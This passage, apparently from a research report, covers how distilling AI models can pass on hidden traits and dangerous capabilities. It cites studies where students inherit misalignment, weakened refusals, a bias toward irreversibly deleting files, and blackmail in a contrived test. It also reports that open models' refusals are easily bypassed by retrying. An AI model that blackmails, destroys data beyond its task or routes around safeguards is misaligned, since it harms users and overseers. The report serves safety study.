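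In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They kept only outputs that were plain lists of numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on them. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy chose owls much more often than before the fine-tuning. The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees.

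A more worrying trait, misalignment, also passed from teacher to student. A teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student still became misaligned, while students of normal teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor the AI classifiers they tried could reliably find the trait in the data.

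Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the number experiment with open models and found that the effect varied by animal and model. Training on an owl-loving teacher's numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's preference for owls from 1.1% to 30.7% on average. The equivalent increase was from 0.6% to 48.1% for whales but only from 1.7% to 6.5% for cats, and results varied widely between runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for owls rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, while preferences for the other four animals stayed below 1%. Training on a malicious teacher's numbers made 29.5% of Qwen's answers misaligned, but only 0.6% of Llama's.

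Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student and its teacher started from the same weights, one small training step to match the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training text is about.

The reason is easiest to see when training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by:

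step = η · Jᵀ J Δ

To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The squared length is zero only if the trait made no difference to the teacher's outputs on that text. A teacher that loves owls has slightly different weights, which slightly change the numbers it writes. The quickest way for the student to match those numbers is to shift its own weights in a similar direction, and that shift also gives it a love of owls.

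The argument fails if the models start from different weights. The student's outputs then respond to weight changes through a different matrix, K, so the product becomes Δ · KᵀJΔ, which can be positive or negative. The student also has to learn every other difference between the two models, and these may outweigh the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

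The theorem covers only one small training step, so it does not guarantee that a particular trait will appear after thousands of them. For each list of numbers, Liu and colleagues calculated how much more likely the model was to produce it when told to love owls than when not. This score barely predicted the effect of training on a single list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group, the group's average score predicted the change after 200 steps much better, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Each example changes the student slightly and the changes add up, which may be why nobody can find the trait by reading the examples.

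A weakened habit of refusing can spread in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusal direction to varying degrees and had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests. To measure how much of the damage had passed on, they divided the student's increase in unsafe answers by the teacher's. With Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, the teacher went from 4% to 92% and the student reached 60%, against 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher:

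(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

The student picked up about three-fifths of its teacher's damage by training on harmless text. With Llama 2, the student picked up at most 32%, and there seemed to be a threshold. When the Llama teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of the requests, its student did so for only 5%.

### Between different model families

A laboratory that copies Claude or GPT into a model of its own does not share a base with its teacher, so subliminal learning in the strict sense should mostly fail. Liu and colleagues tested this with three model families. Each teacher wrote 40,000 lists of numbers, and each student trained on the 10,000 that its own scores picked out as the most owl-related. The table shows how often the students then chose owls, in per cent:

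| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Almost all the transfer happened between models of the same family. The difference was even larger when the teacher was malicious. A Qwen student of a Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, while no student from a different family did so more than 1% of the time.

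But lists of numbers are an extreme case, and distillers collect prose and code. Ordinary answers also carry habits that any model could learn, such as what the writer pays attention to and how readily it goes along with a request. This may be why the dispositions Tang and Yen studied transferred to other base models, while the animal preferences Liu and colleagues studied did not. Tang and Yen found part of the signal in about 2% of the tokens, at points where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite all the answers did not remove the gap.

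The Google DeepMind team found something similar in a realistic setting. After fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. To find the cause, the team fine-tuned the base version of the model several times on the same 10,000 Olmo prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. Both traits appeared when the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. They largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

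Deleting the examples that showed a trait did not remove it. About 7% of the prompts produced answers that mentioned a date, and about 5% produced role-play. Deleting the first group had almost no effect on the confusion about the year, and deleting the second had almost no effect on blackmail. But when the team kept the prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, the traits went away. The student seems to learn different behaviour from the replacement answers, whereas if the examples are only deleted, it picks up the original behaviour from the rest of Gemini's answers.

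Google DeepMind treats this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student started from different weights. The traits also transferred imperfectly, as the students blackmailed more often than their teachers and were less confused about the date. A third trait, expressing distress after a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher. Both Gemini models come from the same company and may have been trained on similar data, so a student from an unrelated laboratory might inherit less.

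Distillation can pass on how an agent acts as well as what it says. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". They trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining plans. When given tasks where deletion was possible but not necessary, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the model before this training.

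Part of this increase came from the short, decisive style of the plans. A comparison student, whose teacher had learned the same style with reversible actions, scored 6.9%. The gap remained when the agents could investigate before acting and their commands were executed. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of those trials, against 11.2% for the comparison student and 6.4% for the untrained model. Results on the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. The students almost always obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade deletion.

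The evidence that the teacher's bias transfers between model families is much weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of cases, against 16.2% before training, and one of the three runs fell well below the starting rate. Dang and colleagues report no comparison student for Qwen on this test. With Llama, distilling from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks raised the rate by 15 points, so the 9-point rise for Qwen may have nothing to do with the teacher's bias.

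Filtering might even have helped pass on the bias. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the comparison teachers', so the mix of tasks that remained may have reflected the bias. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also inherited the bias when the filter removed few plans.

### More data makes traits clearer

These experiments are small beside the campaigns that US companies have reported, and the amount of data matters. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave a teacher an "evil" instruction and trained students on growing sets of its number lists. On 300 open questions, AI judges rated the students' answers as follows:

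| Training examples | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Comparison student of a normal teacher | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% |

Human judges gave slightly higher figures. The student trained on the largest set suggested scams as a way to make quick money and surveillance as a way to run the world. Yet the students were about as likely as before to begin their answers to harmful requests with a refusal. A safety test that counts only refusals would have missed both this change and the dispositions in Tang and Yen's students.

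More data also made the transferred traits more specific. With 1,000 examples, a student whose teacher preferred tigers might come to prefer lions. Only 2 of 16 intended animals stood out from the alternatives at that size, compared with 14 at 40,000 examples. To check that this was not just an effect of longer training, Dong and colleagues held the total at 60,000 training examples, counting repeats, and found that transfer grew with the number of different examples.

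Large amounts of data can partly overcome the barrier to transfer between model families. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was a different AI system, such as Claude or GPT, removed every mention of that name from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the result. With 100,000 examples, the student ranked Claude or GPT first as its own identity. Liu and colleagues used only 10,000 examples per student, which may be one reason they saw so little transfer between families. The experiment with Gemma is another reason not to read much into a Chinese model calling itself Claude, since the student's training examples were not written by Claude and did not name it.

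The smallest of the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 had about 150,000 exchanges, as many as the largest set in this experiment, and the other two had millions. A small trial with a new teacher could therefore miss a trait that appears only after full-scale training. But researchers deliberately gave these teachers strong traits, and the ordinary quirks of a commercial model may leave a fainter signal. Most distillers also mix text from several sources.

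### Flaws in authorised copies

A company that distils its own models is more exposed to inherited flaws than a competitor that distils them. Subliminal learning works best between models with a common base, which is much more likely inside one company than between two. DeepSeek made V4 by distilling several of its own specialist models into one, a process in which a flaw in one model could spread without anyone noticing. Even if US companies blocked every fraudulent account, these flaws would remain, because they also arise in authorised distillation. In the Gemini case, Google owned both the teacher and the student.

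An authorised distiller has better ways to find inherited flaws because it knows how it trained the teacher and can test it freely, while someone copying through an API sees only the teacher's answers. The Nature paper suggests that safety checks should cover where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, because their own filter and an AI auditor had both passed data that transmitted the bias.

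Developers can also intervene during training. Liu and colleagues tracked how far a student was drifting towards a known trait and penalised the drift, which cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% in their Qwen experiment with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. But this method only works if the developer knows which trait to look for. Replacing the teacher's answers on selected prompts, as the Google DeepMind team did, has the same limitation, because the team first had to guess that role-play was behind the blackmail.

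Distillation can also pass on good traits. Students of Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding Qwen teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation, but they also became more cautious when nobody was at risk. If a commercial model's caution transfers in the same way, a laboratory that loses access to that model and switches to a less careful teacher would train students with less of that caution.

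## What a copied capability adds to the danger of misuse

How much distillation adds to the danger of misuse depends on what the copy's user already has. A state laboratory can train its own strong model. Criminal and terrorist groups usually can't, but they can download one. A small group with some technical skill might distil a narrow ability for itself.

### How ordinary skills become dangerous

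A distilled model can gain dangerous skills even if its teacher never gives a dangerous answer. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether one wants to fix it or exploit it, so a model that learns to debug large codebases also learns a good deal of what an attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum extends this argument to science, where reasoning copied from answers to harmless questions may carry over to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. It also expects attackers to value general reasoning, which helps with unfamiliar problems. The Forum offers no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports its argument when tasks are long.

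If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps. A model would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts at p = 90%, and in about 52% at p = 98%. Real attacks are less uniform, because some steps are harder than others and a model can retry. Still, a modest gain in everyday reliability can turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that often works.

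Moonshot and MiniMax tried to copy this kind of skill from Claude, specifically agentic coding and tool use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through the network, it is unclear whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. A model could learn to carry out long plans from copied examples of ordinary agentic work, even if its training data contained no attacks.

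But general ability does not turn into attacking ability automatically. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 with leading US models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.AI is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
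|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Whatever Z.AI copied, GLM-5.2 did not end up as good at attacking software as the best US models. It scored about half as high as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the US models in mathematics and science, but all the scores there are too close to the maximum to separate strong models.

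### State laboratories

Missing safeguards matter least to a laboratory that supplies a military or an intelligence service, because it could retrain a model that refused a military task, whether or not the model had learned from Claude. Without distillation, the military would probably have used a somewhat weaker model or waited a few months for an equally good one.

The Chinese military wanted AI for command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, among other uses, according to a study by the research centre CSET of more than 9,000 of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 (summarised by Wildeford and Bearman). A Jamestown Foundation report from October 2025 found that Chinese military and police bodies were already using DeepSeek's models. According to the Center for a New American Security, Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked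 with a Chinese company on a system built on DeepSeek.

These findings show who uses Chinese models, but not what distillation contributed to those models. US agencies trace organised copying back to at least late 2024, and most of the requests in the CSET study predate it. So the military demand did not depend on distillation, and Chinese developers would have met some of it with whatever they could build.

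Sanctions have stopped Russia from developing frontier models independently, so it benefits from Chinese releases much as a criminal group does, though with far more money and expertise. Wildeford and Bearman also cite a February 2026 CSIS analysis, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for the war in Ukraine. The developers run the models on isolated networks to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance. If distillation improved those models, Russia gained too, without copying anything itself. But a slightly older model could probably do much of this work.

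Cyber operations are the best argument that copying adds danger in a state's hands. The Center for a New American Security warns that Chinese models with the cyber skills of Mythos or GPT-5.5 would make intrusions faster, harder to detect and easier to scale. It names two Chinese hacking groups that could benefit: Volt Typhoon, which has hidden inside critical US infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into major US telecommunications companies. Both groups did this without such models, but more automation could let the same number of skilled people attack more targets.

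In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the model that US officials say Moonshot built with data distilled from Claude Fable 5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

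The joint tests were preliminary and covered only a few benchmarks, but they suggest that K3 was not a near-complete copy of the US frontier in this field. The copying may still have been harmful. Under the simple formula above, finishing one attempt in ten corresponds to about 93% reliability per step, and seven in ten to about 99%. K3 was therefore close to the level at which a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the completion rate. A state also has experienced hackers who can take over where the model fails, so a partial ability is more useful to it than to a novice.

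### Criminals with a downloaded model

Criminal groups can download a distilled model once its developer releases it, but they can also use another open-weight model or buy illegal access to a closed one. Evidence from cyberattacks shows them using both open models and illegal access.

On 22 September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Security professionals originally designed these frameworks to test their own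 defences.

The NCSC said these frameworks had come to cost little to use when combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

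The NCSC found no new kind of weakness in these attacks. It said the tools did what a typical attacker could already do, but faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. So far, AI has added more attacks of a familiar kind. These can still cause a great deal of damage, because many organisations have unpatched systems that were safe only because nobody had bothered to look for them. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

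*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported one such case, which Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described at a conference in November. An attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without telling it how to investigate the target or which services to attack. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries.

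Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He added that easily available models such as DeepSeek's could be powerful for people who know how to use them. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he said. An attacker whose request the model refuses can start a new session and try again.

If older models are good enough for this kind of attack, a better model made by distillation adds little. It might matter more against well-defended targets, which older models can't break into. Distillation may also have improved the older models, but nobody has shown how much of their hacking ability came from it.

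Distillation adds nothing for attackers who use illegal resellers, because they already have access to the original model. Illegal resale can do harm directly. The Center for a New American Security describes a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the service to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. Microsoft sued the service's operators in December 2024. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

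Open models are also cheap for criminals to run. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But repeating an attack helps only if the model can sometimes complete every step, and V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

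K3 has managed every step at least once. If its true success rate on the network is one in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so Moonshot can no longer stop anyone from making those attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty. The NCSC says today's frameworks are easy to detect, so a real organisation would have a good chance of noticing repeated attempts.

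### Whether anyone has traced harm to distillation

No public investigation appears to have traced an attack to an ability that a model gained through distillation. The NCSC and CrowdStrike describe attackers using open models, including some from companies that US developers accuse of copying, but neither says that copying made the attacks possible. The studies of military use also don't show that copying made that use possible.

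This is weak evidence that distillation is harmless, because the harm would be very hard to trace. Investigators would first have to identify the model, and the security company Sophos reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that they often can't prove an attacker used AI at all. Sophos could prove it in one case only because someone had left the attack software on a device it could examine. Investigators would then need to know how much of the model's ability came from its teacher, which is hard even for researchers with no attack to investigate. They would also have to show that the attacker could not have done the same with another model.

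### Biological weapons and the limits of written advice

The greatest fear about terrorists using AI is that a model could help people with no training make a biological weapon. The best experiment on this question gives an idea of what a copy without safeguards might add, although it did not involve distillation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

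Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and that group got further through nearly all the intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

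The trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a moderate one.

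Hong and colleagues gave participants mid-2025 frontier models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. This access was roughly equivalent to having a perfect copy of such a model without its external safeguards. A real student model would probably have been weaker. The comparison group had no AI, while a terrorist today could choose among many open-weight models. Distillation itself should therefore usually add less than the difference between having AI and not having it.

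AI helped much more with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that ranged from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who are better at using AI could probably get more from it.

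The two studies are compatible, because a model can give excellent written advice to someone who still can't keep cells alive. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Distillation copies written answers, so it can pass on the kind of help Zhang and colleagues measured, but not practice at a laboratory bench.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. If that was typical, a copy without safeguards added less danger in 2025 than people usually assume, because the original models' safeguards did little to block such information. The added danger would be greater if developers have since made safeguards much harder to get around.

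Both studies used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so neither establishes what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice. In the laboratory trial, the AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Better models might remove that obstacle, or participants might get stuck at a later, more practical step. People may also have become better at using AI, and tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the need for manual skill. However, the trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which would be a serious obstacle for a terrorist group.

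### Small groups that distil for themselves

A small group can't copy a whole frontier model, but it may need the capability in only one subject. It can try to improve an open-weight model in that subject, as Jahan and Sun did for medicine with $12 of computing. Without distillation, the group would still have the open model, with its refusals removed if necessary, along with published research and any help it could trick a closed model into giving.

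Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues trained an open model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded frontier model (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, January 2026). They reported that this closed about 40% of the capability gap between the two models in one hazardous domain, and that the gain was larger with a stronger frontier model and more training data.

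This is the most direct evidence that distillation can add to the danger of misuse, because it compares the copy with the open model the group would otherwise have used. It also shows that an owner can't solve the problem by blocking every dangerous answer. General skill in a subject is useful for both harmless and harmful tasks, so a student model can learn the skill from the teacher's harmless answers and use it to do harm.

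The remaining gap is large, though, and better written answers are only part of what an attacker needs. The crowd workers couldn't tell whether the imitation chatbots of 2023 had improved or only sounded more confident, and a group without expertise may have the same trouble with its own model. The laboratory trial suggests that even accurate advice would leave novices with a lot of practical work. Distillation should help most when the group already knows the field and lacks a few specific pieces of knowledge, but such a group is also more likely to succeed without it.

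The advantage is also temporary. Once someone releases an open model as good as the group's distilled one, anyone can get the same help by downloading it.

### Whether release matters more than copying

Much of this evidence supports the objection that open-weight models lose their safeguards easily wherever their abilities came from. If so, the decision to publish the weights matters more than whether the developer copied another model. UK AISI reports that refusal training is one of the few protections left after release, and that people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

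Tests of leading open models in 2026 support this. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks as an agent, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting similar work. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

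GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more readily than the US models, though less readily than other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI measured how often the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence about their safeguards, not their knowledge. None of these tests involved changing the models' weights to stop them refusing, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

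The objection is largely right about criminals and terrorists. An original open model would be just as useful to them as a distilled one with the same abilities, and a distilled model that its developer kept private would be useless to them unless they got access to it. Closed models are misused too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in an analysis of Anthropic's threat reports, notes that AI has let unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. But Anthropic could see that misuse because it runs the model, and skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

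But copying can change which model a developer releases and when. If distilling gives a developer's model a dangerous ability sooner, the developer can also release the model sooner, which helps criminals unless another developer would have released an equally capable model by then.

The objection is weakest for a state laboratory, which can use a model without releasing it. Keeping the weights private would protect the public from criminals, but the military that the laboratory supplies could still use the model. A small group could also distil a model and use it without publishing it, though it would need someone else's open model to start from.

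## How the risk grows with the teacher, the data, the compute and open release

The danger that a distilled model adds depends on five things: what the teacher can do, how much of that the student recovers, how much sooner people get the ability, how many of them can run the copy, and how ready defenders are. A rough formula combines them:

added risk = n · h(s · T) · E

T is the teacher's ability and s is the share of it that the student recovers, so the copy's ability is s · T. The function h gives the expected harm per month that one malicious user could do with a model of that ability while defenders are unprepared, beyond what they could do with a weaker model. n is the number of malicious users who can run the copy. E is the number of extra months they have that ability before defenders are ready, compared with a world without distillation.

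Nobody can measure all of these factors, and ability is not really a single number. But the factors multiply, so a campaign that looks alarming on one factor adds no risk if another is zero. The amount of copied data matters only if it raises s or makes the ability available sooner, so ten times as many exchanges with Claude do not mean ten times the danger.

### The teacher's ability

Harm rises unevenly with ability. If a task is far beyond a model, a slightly better model will fail at it too, but near the threshold a small gain can be enough to succeed. Suppose an attack needs an ability of 100 on an invented scale, and a student recovers 85% of its teacher's ability. A teacher at 110 produces a student at 93.5, which fails, while a teacher at 120 produces one at 102, which succeeds. The second teacher is only 9% better, but the harm its student can do rises from almost nothing to the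 full harm of the attack. Real thresholds are less sharp, though long attacks behave in a similar way, because a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the chance of finishing.

The risk can therefore grow even if copies get no closer to the frontier, because the frontier moves. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this happening with open-weight models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, though neither completed the hardest network. UK AISI judged that open models were about as far behind the frontier as before, but that anyone could now download a model that was better at hacking.

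According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5, possibly because attacking a whole network takes more than writing exploits.

### How much the student recovers

The most thorough study of recovery is by researchers at Apple and Oxford. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model by its loss, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

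Lₛ = Lₜ + M · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Lₛ and Lₜ are the losses of the student and the teacher. N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The remaining letters in the bracket are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. M depends mainly on how good the teacher is:

M = Lₜ^(−c₀) · (1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ · U))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ · f₁)

U is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are other fitted constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

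The first term, Lₜ, is the level that the student approaches as it gets larger and sees more data. Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall. (The formula always leaves the student at least slightly behind, although a few students in the experiments overtook their teachers.)

Copying more data eventually stops helping much because it shrinks only one of the two terms in the bracket. Those terms are the shortfall due to the student's size, A / N^α, and the shortfall due to data, B / D^β. If β were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the data would halve the data term and leave the size term unchanged. Once the data term is small, only a bigger student can get much more out of the same teacher. A laboratory that collects a trillion tokens may therefore gain little over one that collects 100 billion for a student of the same size.

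M explains why a better teacher can stop helping. As the teacher improves, Lₜ falls but M rises, because a strong teacher's predictions are harder for the student to match. With a very strong teacher, the second factor in M is close to 1 and the formula reduces to roughly:

Lₛ = Lₜ + R / Lₜ^c₀

R stands for the whole bracket, so it is smaller for a student with more parameters or more data. The table uses invented values, with c₀ = 3, R = 8 for a small student and R = 4 for a large one:

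| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Large student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 | 3.01 | 2.76 |
| 2.2 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| 1.8 | 3.17 | 2.49 |
| 1.6 | 3.55 | 2.58 |

Both students benefit from better teachers at first. The small student does best with a teacher whose loss is about 2.2, and a teacher with a loss of 1.6 leaves it worse off than the worst teacher in the table does. The large student keeps improving until the teacher's loss falls to about 1.9. In the simplified formula, the best teacher's loss is (c₀ · R)^(1 / (c₀ + 1)), which falls as R falls, so a student that can learn better has a better ideal teacher.

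*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size alone determines the best size of teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time therefore suits a student as well or as badly as a large one trained briefly to the same loss. The mismatch between teacher and student is in what each can learn, which depends only partly on size.

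If frontier models behave the same way, improvements in Claude or GPT mostly help distillers who can train very large students. Moonshot can benefit from a better teacher that would be wasted on a small group with one graphics card.

The study also found that, with enough data or compute, a student trained without a teacher always caught up with a distilled one. Larger students needed more to catch up. Below that point, distillation was more efficient, but only if the teacher had already been trained or had other uses. Training a teacher just to distil it once was never worthwhile. Someone copying a commercial model is in the most favourable position, because its owner has already paid for the training.

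The fitted numbers should not be applied to distillation from API text, because students in the study saw the teacher's full probabilities for every token. Sampled text would probably take more tokens to convey as much. The students also learned from scratch on English web pages, while most distillers start with a model that is already capable. Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Loss on web text is also a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

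The general pattern has better support. Small students of R1 scored lower than large ones, and in fine-tuning experiments that used only text, the strongest teacher was often not the best. In the small-group experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the gain grew with the teacher's strength and the amount of data. That result also fits the formula if those students had not yet reached the turning point.

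### How much sooner the ability arrives

A student that falls short of today's frontier still matches the frontier of some earlier month, so its shortfall can be measured as a delay. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its general index. At about two points a month, each extra point a student recovers would make an ability available roughly two weeks sooner.

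*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. It counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the developer published the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

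Hacking ability takes longer to spread than general ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, which require long sequences of steps.

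| Source | Ability | When measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
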